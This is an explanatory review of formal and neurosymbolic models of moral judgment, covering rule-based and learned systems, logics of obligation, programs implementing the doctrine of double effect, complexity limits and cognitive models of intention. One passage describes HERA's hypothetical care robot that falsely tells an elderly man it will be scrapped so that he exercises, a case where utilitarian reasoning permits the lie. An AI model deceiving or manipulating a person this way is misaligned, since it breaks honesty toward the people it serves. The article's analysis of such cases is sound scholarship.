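# Computing moral judgments with neurosymbolic AI: can a formal model be both rigorous and faithful to people?

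## What does it mean to compute a moral judgment?

A computational model of moral judgment is a procedure that takes a description of a situation and returns a moral verdict, which may be a label such as "permissible" or "wrong", or a number for how wrong something is. Engineers build these models to make software that behaves acceptably around people. Psychologists build them to find out how people reach their judgments, since a theory written as a program leaves less room for vagueness than one written in prose.

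The engineering side of this work is called machine ethics. Its practitioners sort their methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, the labels in the title of a 2005 article by Allen, Smit and Wallach. A top-down designer writes the rules, for instance that a self-driving car must never strike a human. A bottom-up designer supplies examples of correct decisions and lets the machine find the pattern. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, point out that written rules are too general to handle some unusual cases, and that a machine that learns from examples errs when an exception looks nothing like its training data. Early systems were mostly logic programs. Researchers then turned to language models trained on very large sets of human moral judgments. According to *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), these models typically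 matched people on about 70 to 85% of test questions. Hybrid designs try to combine the strengths of top-down and bottom-up methods, and neurosymbolic systems are their current form.

Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, claims that neurosymbolic systems can use his equations to reach moral verdicts by a method that is both "mathematically rigorous" and "faithful to human moral cognition". Rigor and faithfulness each involve several requirements, and a model can meet some of them but not others.

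### One case, three kinds of system

*Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024) tests its models on a case in which five people are queuing for a single-person bathroom at a concert venue. The person at the back is about to vomit and walks straight to the front. Is that acceptable?

A symbolic system works on explicit facts, rules or equations whose terms have a stated meaning. Awad and colleagues consider, for example, the simple rule that people may cut in line only if they are not after the main service the line provides. Under this rule, someone may skip the bathroom line to get a forgotten jacket but not to use the toilet. The person about to vomit wants the toilet, so a program applying the rule forbids cutting. That answer looks wrong, but anyone can see which rule produced it and add an exception for emergencies. The larger problem is that the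 program cannot interpret the story itself, so a person first has to translate it into facts such as "wants the main service: yes".

A learned system gets its behaviour from examples. Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, is one of the systems that Jin and colleagues tested. Such a model accepts the story in plain English and may well answer that skipping is fine, but it is hard to find out why. The model calculates its answer from an enormous number of learned weights, none of which a reader could identify as standing for "emergency". A language model can also generate a justification on request, but that text need not describe the calculation that produced the verdict.

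A neurosymbolic system joins a learned component, usually a language model, to explicit rules, equations or logic. In the most common arrangement, the language model does the feature extraction, turning the story into the values that the symbolic part needs. Suppose the symbolic part permits skipping the line whenever the benefit to the person skipping is greater than the total burden on the people ahead. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the language model returns a benefit of 40 on a scale that ends at 50, and a burden of 3 for each of the four people ahead. The symbolic part computes 40 − 4 × 3 = 28, which is above zero, and permits the skip. Anyone who doubts the verdict can check the arithmetic or dispute the language model's estimate of the benefit.

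Varshney would also have language models label who acts, who suffers and what caused what, and use algebra to compute the judgment from those labels. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) connect the learned and formal parts differently. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, they let a user query a neural network in a formal logic and then train the network on the user's corrections, so the logic shapes what the network learns rather than only processing its output.

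### Describing people's judgments and saying what is right

"It is acceptable to skip the queue" can express two claims. The descriptive claim is that most people, if asked about this case, would say yes. The normative claim is that skipping the queue really is acceptable. A survey can refute the first claim but can't settle the second, because most people might be mistaken.

Awad and colleagues present their work as descriptive, a study of what people think is right or wrong. Varshney is also careful to limit his claims, saying that he offers a mathematical version of an existing psychological theory but neither defends the theory against its rivals nor presents evidence for it. But a description of people's judgments can easily become a guide to conduct. Awad and colleagues also intend to use their data to generate plans that conform to moral standards for artificial agents to follow, and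 once an agent acts on a prediction of what people would accept, it is using the description as a guide. Predicting people's judgments accurately does not show that an agent should act on them.

### What rigour requires

A rigorous model has explicit definitions, is internally consistent, and derives its verdicts from the inputs by a procedure anyone can check. Rigor also requires tractability, because a procedure that would take a thousand years to finish can be checked only in principle.

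Defining terms explicitly is harder than it sounds. The verdict of the queue rule above depends on how "main service" is defined. Awad and colleagues took the main service of a deli line to be the sale of an item, so a customer who has dropped a spoon and wants another is not asking for it and can skip the line. They concede that someone might instead take it to be getting anything from the cashier, in which case the same rule requires the customer to wait.

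Consistency means that the rules never yield both a verdict and its opposite. If a program has the rules "never skip a queue" and "always spare bystanders an avoidable harm", the same act is both forbidden and required in the vomiting case. In classical logic, every conclusion follows from a contradiction, including absurd ones, so the designer has to rank the rules, add exceptions, or choose a logic that tolerates conflict.

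A checkable derivation lets the reader repeat each step from the inputs to the verdict. In a neurosymbolic system, the derivation begins only after a language model has supplied input values, so it guarantees that the verdict follows only if those values describe the situation. For example, the subtraction 40 − 12 = 28 is correct, but it is no evidence that the model was right to supply 40.

A model is tractable if the computation it requires stays manageable as the model grows. Ten yes/no features produce 1,024 possible situations, and thirty produce more than a billion. Clever methods can often avoid listing them all. Awad and colleagues build on conditional preference networks, which are diagrams that record which option someone prefers given the state of other things. Finding the best outcome in such a network is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows a method that stays fast on the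 worst cases as the network grows. The search is quick if no chain of dependencies loops back on itself.

A program can be explicit, consistent, checkable and fast even if its rule has nothing to do with morality. For example, it could let people skip the queue if and only if they are wearing brown shoes.

### What fidelity requires

Fidelity is agreement with human moral judgment. A model can agree with people in its verdicts, in the features it uses, or in how it gets from those features to a verdict. Agreement in verdicts is the easiest to test, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same features or process as people do.

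Suppose people let someone skip the bathroom queue when the need is urgent. A researcher tests two models on four cases: someone about to vomit, someone with a sudden nosebleed, someone who wants to check their hair and someone who is bored of waiting. People let the first two skip and refuse the others. One model permits skipping when the need is urgent, and the other permits it when the story mentions a bodily fluid, so both match people's judgments in all four cases. The researcher then adds a parent at the back of the line who hears their toddler crying behind the locked bathroom door. The fluid model wrongly predicts that people would make the parent wait. It also wrongly predicts that they would let a man skip to rinse dried blood off his jacket, although his need isn't urgent.

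There are grounds for the same suspicion about real models. Jin and colleagues checked whether InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, gave similar verdicts to stories with similar wording. The correlation was weak over their whole set, at 0.19, but it was 0.90 among the stories about bathroom queues. That subset is small, and another subset had a strongly negative correlation, so the 0.90 suggests a problem but isn't a reliable estimate of its size. Adding explicit logic doesn't remove the problem. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez discuss "reasoning shortcuts", in which a network learns concepts that satisfy every logical constraint but don't mean what people mean by them. The bodily-fluid detector, if labelled "urgent", would be an example. The best defence is to vary one feature of a story at a time, as psychologists do when they construct theirs, and check whether the model's verdicts change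 when people's do.

Process is even harder to identify. Two models might both use the costs and benefits that people use, but one might add them up every time while the other follows a rule unless the stakes are high. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that people behave more like the second model. As the stakes rose in two dilemmas, more people gave up the general rule for more effortful reasoning. The evidence that language models do the same was mixed. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also raises the question of whether the models' human-like verdicts come from an internal conceptual structure or from superficial "moral mimicry".

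Researchers must also decide whose judgment the model should match. Jin and colleagues predict the trend in a population, and they note that their participants all live in the United States. A model can predict a population's average judgment well without describing how any individual thinks. Suppose half of a group always enforces the rule against cutting in line and the other half always weighs the consequences. A model that gives some weight to both may predict the group's percentages very well, even though no member thinks that way.

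### Measuring the fit

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's yes or no matches the majority's. When one answer is common, a model can score well while ignoring the details of each case. In the 148 cases that Jin and colleagues assembled, the majority favoured keeping to the rule in 60.8%, so a program that always answers "no" is 60.8% accurate.

The F1 score corrects for some of this. For a given answer, precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of that answer that were correct, and recall (R) is the share of cases with that correct answer that the model got right. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either P or R is low. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" according to how often each is the correct answer. The program that always answers "no" has a precision of 0.608 and a recall of 1 for "no", so its F1 for that answer is 0.756. Its F1 for "yes" is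 zero. Its weighted F1 is therefore 0.608 × 0.756, or about 0.46, which is the figure Jin and colleagues report.

Neither score reflects the size of the majority, but mean absolute error does, because it averages the gap in each case between the model's predicted share of people saying yes and the actual share. A lower error is better. The human percentages in the table are rounded from Jin and colleagues, and the two models are invented.

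| Is it OK to break the rule? | People saying yes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping an airport line, flight leaves in three hours | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Skipping a deli line, diabetic who urgently needs sugar | 88% | 100% | 90% |
| Jumping into a pool with a big splash, where the ban protects artwork | 32% | 0% | 35% |
| Jumping into the same pool to escape a bee | 70% | 100% | 45% |
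| **Accuracy** | | 100% | 75% |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Model A has perfect accuracy, but it predicts no more disagreement about the bee than about the diabetic, even though three in ten people disagreed with the majority about the bee. Model B gets one close case wrong but is otherwise much closer to what people said. A designer who looked only at accuracy would pick Model A.

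Correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is unaffected by a constant gap between them or a difference in spread. If people rate three acts 2, 4 and 6 and a model rates them 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1, even though the model is off by two points on average. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing two ChatGPT models with 940 people. The ratings correlated highly but differed clearly in 52 of 60 situations.

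All of these scores should be compared with a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much people disagree with each other and with themselves. Seven people in ten accepted the jump away from the bee, so a model given only the story, with no information about the person answering, can match at most 70% of individual answers to it. That limit averages about 80% over the four cases in the table. A model scoring 78% on them would be close to the limit, and a researcher who sees 95% should look for an error. Information about the person answering raises the limit, but only as far as that person would give the same answer if asked again. Predictions of group percentages have a ceiling too, because those percentages come from samples. With 60 respondents, a figure of 70% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so no model should be expected to match it exactly.

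### Why the two aims seem to conflict

Awad and colleagues labelled each of their queue stories with two yes/no features: whether the person wants the main service, and whether they have already waited. Someone about to vomit, someone who just needs the toilet, and someone whose friend is at the front all get the same labels, because each wants the service and hasn't waited. A model restricted to these two features must treat all three alike, however rigorous the proofs about it are.

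The obvious remedy is to add features, such as how badly off the person will be, how long the others will wait, and what would happen if everyone in that position did the same. Awad and colleagues asked their participants about such things. Each added feature needs a definition, a value supplied by a person or language model, and a place in the calculation, which makes the model a little less simple and harder to check. But leaving a feature out may remove what people respond to.

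How bad this conflict is depends on how much of the story people use when they judge it. More detail doesn't necessarily make an account more useful. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez remark that explaining an image through logical relations between pixels could be precise and still useless, because the explanation is at the wrong level of abstraction. A model can be small enough to check and still match people's judgments about queues closely if three or four well-chosen features account for most of those judgments, but not if people draw on a different handful of considerations for every new story.

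## What can a logic-based moral model guarantee, and at what cost?

Logic is the obvious tool for producing moral verdicts that others can check, but someone still has to supply the premises, and a program has to find a proof in reasonable time.

### Obligations and exceptions

Deontic logic is the logic of what an agent must, may and must not do. It adds three operators to ordinary logic: **O** for obligation, **P** for permission and **F** for prohibition. *NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025) uses them in a design for artificial agents. In that design, **P** open means the agent may open the door, and a conditional obligation requires the agent to send water to a community that has just gone a day without it. In the standard systems, forbidding an act is the same as requiring the agent not to do it, and permitting an act is the same as not forbidding it. *NAEL* also adopts the usual axiom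 that whatever is obligatory is permitted (**O**a → **P**a).

This axiom rules out moral conflict. Suppose a therapist must keep a patient's whereabouts secret and must also report them when the patient is in danger. When the patient is in danger, reporting is obligatory, so by the axiom it is permitted and therefore not forbidden. But the duty of secrecy forbids it, so the two rules contradict each other, which classical logic does not allow.

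The designer could write the exception into the rule, as in "keep the secret unless the patient is in danger", but further cases will need further exceptions. Classical logic is also monotonic, so a new premise never cancels a conclusion already drawn. If a program has proved that it must keep the secret, it can't withdraw that conclusion when the danger is added as a premise, although a sensible person would.

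Defeasible logic allows such withdrawals. A defeasible rule, or default, supports its conclusion unless something stronger opposes it. In the version developed by the philosopher John Horty, a theory consists of facts, defaults that link facts to the actions they favour, and a ranking of the defaults. If two defaults favour incompatible actions, the higher-ranked one prevails and the other stays in force for later cases. If the ranking doesn't settle the conflict, the logic leaves it unresolved. The designer therefore no longer has to foresee every exception, but does have to rank the considerations.

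### The doctrine of double effect as a program

The doctrine of double effect, which began in Catholic theology, is a test for acts that have both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote it in a logic with operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. An act passes their test if it meets five conditions:

1. The act is not forbidden in itself.
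2. Its net benefit is greater than a chosen threshold.
3. The agent intends a good effect and does not intend any bad one.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good effect.
5. The agent would rather not have to act at all, and does so only because the situation leaves no better way out.

The program omits the fifth condition because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances, which is hard to automate.

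The fourth condition needs a definition of "means". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord delete from the premises every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, then check whether the good effect still follows. If it doesn't, the bad effect was a means to the good one.

The program is tested on two well-known cases in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people who can't get out of the way. In the first, the agent can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing that person in front of it. Each death has a utility of −1, and the threshold for net benefit is 0.5.

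| Condition | Throwing the switch | Pushing the person |
|---|---|---|
| Not forbidden in itself | Passes | Passes |
| Net benefit above 0.5 | Passes: one death instead of two | Passes: one death instead of two |
| Good effect intended, no bad one | Passes: the aim is to save the two | Passes: the aim is to save the two |
| No bad effect as a means | Passes: without the third person, the trolley still turns away | Fails: without the third person, nothing stops the trolley |

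The program therefore permits the switch and forbids the push. With fewer than 40 formulas describing each case, no step took much more than a second.

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) uses a simpler formalism. HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) is a software library that represents a situation as a set of yes/no variables for actions and consequences. Equations specify which variables cause which, and the modeller also enters utilities and the agent's intentions. HERA's version of the doctrine also has five clauses. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must intend something good, the agent must intend nothing bad, no bad consequence may be a means to a good one, and the total utility of the consequences must be positive.

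HERA tests for means by checking whether one thing is a but-for cause of another, meaning that the second would not have happened without the first. In its switch case, five people are on the main track, and the equations are c₁ := a₁ (the one person dies if the agent throws the switch) and c₂ := ¬a₁ (the five die if the agent doesn't). The death of the one has utility −1 and the survival of the five has utility +5. Throwing a switch is neutral, and the agent intends only to save the five. HERA checks the fourth clause by setting c₁ to false while leaving the switch thrown. The five still survive, so the one death was not a means. The total utility is also positive (−1 + 5 = 4), so HERA permits the act.

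*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends the approach from single acts to sequences of acts and includes a footbridge case. A large man is either on the bridge or dead on the track, and the trolley kills five people if he is on the bridge. The modellers assume that pushing him is bad in itself and give it a utility of −1, so it fails the first clause of double effect. It also fails the fourth, because if the man weren't dead on the track, he would be on the bridge and the five would die.

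Other principles give other verdicts on the same two encodings:

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology: no act in the plan is bad in itself | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Utilitarianism: no reachable outcome is better | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do no harm: the plan causes no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Asimov's first law: neither cause harm nor allow avoidable harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

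### Premises that nobody has proved

Anyone can confirm that all these verdicts follow from their encodings. This does not show that the encodings fit the situations, and small encoding choices can decide a verdict. The deontological ban on pushing is the clearest example, since it is just the −1 that the modellers entered.

The fourth clause is also sensitive to how the modeller chooses variables. Lindner and colleagues treat "dead on the track" as a single fact, so their model cannot separate the man's death from his blocking of the trolley. Suppose a modeller instead used separate variables for his body being on the track and for his death. His body would then stop the trolley, and his death would be a side effect, because the five would survive even if he did too. The fourth clause would no longer rule out the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord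 avoid it here because their test deletes the whole man rather than only his death, but they admit that this is crude. For example, if a bat hits a window, deleting everything involved in the blow also deletes the window.

One of HERA's own examples is a boat sinking under the weight of four people, where throwing the biggest man into the sea would save the other three. This resembles the footbridge case, yet HERA's double effect clauses permit it. In the encoding, the big man dies if the crew throws him out or if the boat sinks. He would have died anyway, so the throw isn't a but-for cause of his death, and his death isn't what keeps the boat afloat. But the same case can also be encoded with a variable for the man being in the sea, which has a utility of −1 and causes the boat to stay afloat. A bad consequence is then the means to a good one, so the fourth clause forbids the throw.

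Translating a clause from English into symbols can introduce errors. The first condition in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's paper is that the act is not forbidden, but the formula printed beneath it seems to have one negation too many. Read literally, it requires that there be no proof that the act is permitted. A prover would apply the formula as written. A principle can also have more than one reasonable formal reading. HERA adds up the utilities of the consequences that the act caused, whereas Juno, a later version of HERA described in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), adds up the utilities of all the consequences that hold.

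Intentions are another input that someone must supply. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intended to kill this one. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, though an observer would see no difference. They conclude that nobody can verify a black-box system's compliance with the doctrine. Asking the system what it intends would mean trusting its report. Their own simulation avoids this problem because they put in an obligation to save the two people, and the logic derives the intention from it.

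In HERA, a person has to build the causal model. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) calls this an important concern, because the robot cannot change its causal graph when it encounters new information or a new environment. In some later systems, a language model writes the formal description and passes it to a solver. This removes the need for a human modeller, but the description can still be wrong.

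A proof also can't show that the principle is right. In another of HERA's cases, a care robot gets an elderly man to exercise by telling him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. Utilitarianism permits the lie because his health outweighs a false belief, but double effect forbids it because the false belief is what makes him exercise. Both verdicts follow correctly from the same model. Lindner and colleagues see an advantage in holding several principles, since a robot whose principles conflict could hesitate and ask a human.

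### Do the verdicts match anyone's?

There is little direct evidence that these programs agree with people. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord rely on a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues, in which many participants judged trolley cases in line with double effect, regardless of background. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated only two of its 19 cases and collected no judgments of their own. Two correct verdicts are weak support for a rule, especially when the two cases, the switch and the push, are the textbook illustrations of it.

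They also mention a case that counts against the doctrine. In another of Hauser's scenarios, the agent throws a switch and the resulting harm serves as a means, yet people tend to find the act permissible. To cover such cases, the philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a "doctrine of triple effect", which allows the act so long as the agent doesn't intend the harm. Amending a principle after each mismatch will improve its fit to the known cases, but only new cases can test whether the amended version describes people's judgments any better.

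People may also judge machines by different rules than they apply to each other. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people judged a moral dilemma differently when a robot faced it. A doctrine that fits how people judge human bystanders could therefore be a poor guide to what they would accept from a machine that switches a trolley.

Some designers use experts as the standard instead. GenEth, a program by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, derives a general principle from example dilemmas where ethicists agree on the right action. The Andersons evaluated it by comparing its choices with ethicists' choices. This comparison measures agreement only in verdicts, and a panel with different convictions might not have agreed with the program.

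### Explicit reasons around a learned agent

The systems above reason about situations that a person has already encoded. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the logic around a learned agent, which could be a language model. It divides the work among three modules. A moral module uses Horty's default logic to work out which broad types of action, such as "protect this information", are permissible. The learned agent then picks a specific action that serves its task, and a guard blocks that action unless it belongs to a permitted type. A moral advisor outside the system, who might be a person or a committee, corrects mistakes by naming the action the system should have taken and the reason for it.

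Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant. It starts with a default to protect private data and a higher-ranked default to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private, so the moral module applies the data-protection default, and the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk. The moral module then adds a third default, to report such risks, and ranks it above data protection.

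The patient then sends a similar message and asks the assistant not to intervene. Reporting the risk now outranks privacy, but nobody has ranked it against following the patient's wishes. The moral module therefore classifies both courses as permissible and leaves the choice to the learned agent, which calls for help, partly because this best serves its therapeutic goal. So the opaque part of the system makes the hardest moral decision, on grounds that the design was meant to keep separate from moral reasoning. Unlike with a plain language model, anyone inspecting the rules could at least see that the ranking is missing, and an advisor could add it afterwards.

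The guard's assurance is limited too. The guard can refuse a call to a number that doesn't belong to an emergency service, but Jahn and colleagues say the check may be probabilistic at best in less clear-cut cases. The guard again depends on feature extraction, because the system must first recognise that a message contains private data or a threat of harm.

Jahn and colleagues report no test results for GRACE, but they cite two proof-of-concept programs, one for a reinforcement-learning agent and one for a language model, as a sign that the design is feasible. They plan to study how much the moral constraints reduce performance, whether the agent reliably follows them, and whether real overseers can teach the system by giving reasons.

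### How long a verdict takes

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, usually in the worst case. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, introduces it with a salad bar. If each ingredient has a fixed taste value, a customer can judge 1,000 ingredients in 1,000 steps. But two delicious ingredients can be disgusting together, so to be sure of the best salad, the customer has to consider every combination. At one combination per second, 30 ingredients would take about 34 years. Even at a billion per second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years (the paper prints 37 billion, apparently a slip). Moral choices can have the same structure. For example, two medicines may each help a patient but be fatal together.

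The results here use four complexity classes. A problem is in P if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check that quickly, even if finding the evidence is slow. It is in co-NP if the same holds for "no" answers, as when a single counterexample refutes a claim. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory limited to a fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. The hardest problems in a class are called "complete" for that class. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for the complete problems of NP, co-NP or PSPACE, but nobody has proved this.

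Lindner and colleagues asked how hard it is to judge a plan under different moral principles. A plan is easy to judge under their deontological principle because the moral value of each action is checked in turn, so a plan twice as long takes twice as long to judge.

Checking that a plan does no harm is co-NP-complete. If a plan ends with someone injured, it is acceptable only if the injury would have occurred no matter which of its actions the agent had skipped. The program has to check every subset of actions the agent could have skipped, and each extra action doubles the number of subsets. But to show that a plan is unacceptable, it is enough to find one subset whose omission would have prevented the injury. Utilitarian judgment is PSPACE-complete, because the program must check that no state the agent could have reached is better, and reaching some of those states may take an extremely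 long sequence of actions.

The deontological check is fast because a person has already decided and written down which actions are bad, so its speed is not a point in favour of deontology. Reynolds (2005) framed the problem differently and found that both consequentialism and deontology take exponential time in the worst case. These classifications describe particular formal problems, and a single moral theory can give rise to many such problems.

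Stenseke surveys problems drawn from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, finds most of them intractable, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This result applies to machines that always find the ideal answer, even on the worst possible inputs. Many problems that are intractable to solve exactly have fast approximate methods with a known limit on the error, and the trolley programs above finish in about a second. A designer who uses approximate methods loses the guarantee of an optimal verdict in every case. The same limits presumably apply to brains. If so, people can't be solving these problems exactly either, and a theory of human judgment that requires them to is probably wrong. Wu and colleagues' finding that people save effortful reasoning for high stakes is consistent with this.

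More expressive logics create a more basic difficulty. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose a logic that can state facts about all people or all times, and about what one agent believes another intends, which HERA's yes/no variables can't do directly. But their logic extends first-order logic, which is already undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every set of premises and every statement, whether the statement follows. In first-order logic, a systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may never end if none does.

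Undecidability directly affects the doctrine of double effect. The program has to establish that the premises do not imply that the agent intends harm, and no procedure can confirm this in every case. In 2019, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler could still only sketch an algorithm to help automate proofs in this logic (*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*). Lerma and Peñaloza try to avoid undecidability by reasoning separately in logics for duties, viewpoints and beliefs and exchanging results between them, though they accept that some information may be lost.

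### Breadth against depth

A machine that can't consider everything has to choose what to leave out. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes this choice as a trade-off between how much of the world a moral model represents and how far ahead it looks. The paper treats the morally relevant world as a network in which nodes are people or groups and links show who affects whom. Moral breadth, b, is the total number of nodes and links the agent represents. Moral depth, H, is the number of future steps for which it works out consequences.

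Their example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" between them. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. If the moderator looks two steps ahead, the broader sanction seems better, with a score of −0.088 against −0.297. At ten steps the order reverses because resentment has built up, and over an unlimited future the narrow sanction scores −0.634 against −0.955. A moderator with too little depth, who doesn't look far enough ahead, therefore picks the worse option. So does one with too little breadth, who treats the extremists and the connector as a single group and so can't sanction the extremists alone.

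To turn this into a general law, Kanwal and colleagues assume that the cost of moral reasoning is

αb + βbHᵖ,

where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. The first term is the cost of representing the network and the second is the cost of simulating it. With a fixed budget, the greatest affordable depth then shrinks roughly in proportion to b^(−1/p). Take a budget of 1,000, with α, β and p all equal to 1. An agent with a breadth of 10 can look 99 steps ahead, but one with a breadth of 100 can manage only 9. If p is 2, the same two agents can look 9 and 3 steps ahead, so the trade-off is much milder.

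The algebra is sound, but Kanwal and colleagues assume the trade-off rather than prove it. They "conjecture" lower bounds on the costs and choose a formula that respects those bounds and is easy to work with. Their argument for the bound on reasoning costs assumes that an agent evaluates the future by simulating it one step at a time, but some systems allow shortcuts. The social network in their example follows linear equations, and the long-run behaviour of such equations can often be calculated without simulating each step. In those cases, extra depth may require very little extra computation.

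Kanwal and colleagues also place ethical theories on this map. Utilitarianism, for example, uses its limited resources for breadth, while contractualism, which depends on whether each person affected could reasonably object, uses them for depth. They call these placements caricatures. The scoring also rests on a philosophical assumption, because it measures every strategy by how far it falls short of an ideal agent that maximises a sum of welfare over time. On this measure, a deontologist who refuses to push the man off the footbridge would count as approximating that sum with limited resources. Many deontologists would reply that they had calculated the sum correctly and considered it irrelevant.

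## Which formal models were built from the way people judge?

Cognitive models start from people's judgments, whereas logic-based programs such as HERA start from a principle that philosophers defend and apply it to cases. To build a cognitive model, a psychologist writes stories that differ in one or two features, asks many people to judge them, and looks for a rule that would produce the same pattern of answers. That rule can then serve as the symbolic part of a neurosymbolic system. Most of these models return a probability rather than a yes or no, because people rarely all agree.

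### Moral grammar

Native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, thinks moral judgment works in a similar way. According to his theory of moral grammar, people unconsciously turn a story into a structured description of the act and then apply a few rules to that description.

The description of an act has to cover more than bodily movements. In an example from Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), someone raises a hand and hits a person who is getting up from her chair. Observers may blame the hand-raiser more if the aim was to hit her than if it was to answer a question. Mikhail therefore arranges the parts of an act in a tree. The trunk starts at the bottom with a movement, such as throwing a switch, and continues up through the things the agent does by making that movement,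 such as turning a trolley and so saving five people. Everything on the trunk below the goal is a means. Effects that don't help to bring about the goal, such as the death of someone on a side track, branch off as side effects. The rules that apply to the tree are close to the doctrine of double effect, but Mikhail offers them as an account of what people compute, whether or not they have heard of the doctrine.

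One test compares the ordinary side track with one that loops back towards the five people, so that the trolley will still kill them unless it hits a man on the loop and stops. Both cases trade one life for five, but on the loop, hitting the man is on the trunk of the tree because it is the means of saving the five. Mikhail reported in 2007 that people do judge throwing the switch less permissible on the loop.

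Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, tested the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect outside trolley problems. They asked 100 people about ten scenarios, including one in which an architect renovates a park and residents can't use it for a while. Participants found an act less permissible when the harm was a means, and they were more likely to call the harm intended. But the estimated effect on permissibility was only 0.09, compared with 0.24 for whether the harm would have happened anyway. The researchers didn't find the predicted difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it. They used only mild harms because severe harm can hide other effects.

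Moral grammar thus identifies a feature that people respond to, but its rules give only a yes or no. That fits the loop case badly, since people judge it more harshly than the side-track case, yet in Hauser's study they tended to permit a switch case of this kind. The tree also requires the agent's goal as an input, which an observer usually has to guess from the agent's actions.

### Working out what the agent intended

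*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a model that infers the agent's intention and gives graded verdicts. Its input is an influence diagram, a chart of the agent's choices, the events that depend on them and the value the agent places on each result. In the side-track case, the switch determines the trolley's path, and the path determines who dies. Each life is worth one unit to the agent, so the model calculates that throwing the switch is the best choice.

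It then removes parts of the diagram and solves it again. If the best choice changes, the agent intended the part that was removed. Without the five people on the main track, the agent would have no reason to touch the switch, so she intends to save them. Without the one person on the side track, she would throw it anyway, so his death is a side effect. On the loop, the trolley has to hit the man for the five to survive, so the agent intends the hit. She doesn't intend his death, because she would do the same if he survived. This is another instance of the problem of closeness, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the intended hit is enough to explain why people judge the loop more harshly.

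The method also covers plans with several steps. Suppose one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch further along leads to an empty track. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, which looks terrible unless the agent also means to throw the second. The model infers that she does, so the researchers expected people to permit the first throw, but they left the experiment for later.

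An observer doesn't know what the agent values. Perhaps she wants someone dead, or thinks her brother matters more than strangers. The program therefore draws a possible set of desires and norms at random, works out what an agent with those values would do, and keeps the draw only if it matches the observed action. After many draws, the share of the kept ones in which the agent intended harm gives a probability, P. The model turns P into an intention score, turns the number of lives saved minus lives lost (Δ) into an outcome score, and combines them:

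intention score = 1 / (1 + exp(−7((1 − P) − 0.7)))

outcome score = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3Δ))

permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × outcome score

Here exp(x) means the constant *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If flipping a switch saves five people and kills one, Δ is 4 and the outcome score is 0.77. If P is 0.1 (an invented value), the intention score is 0.80 and permissibility is 0.80. If P is 0.6, perhaps because the victim is the agent's brother and the observer suspects a grudge, the intention score drops to 0.11 and permissibility to 0.24, although the same number of people live and die.

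The experiment asked 100 people about a man called Hank who throws a switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, in 11 combinations. People said whether the act was permissible, whether Hank threw the switch to kill those on the side track, and whether he threw it to save those on the main track. They found the act more permissible the more lives it saved, and less permissible if it killed the brother. In every combination, they were more likely to say that Hank acted to save than that he acted to kill. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, and a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five reached 0.95.

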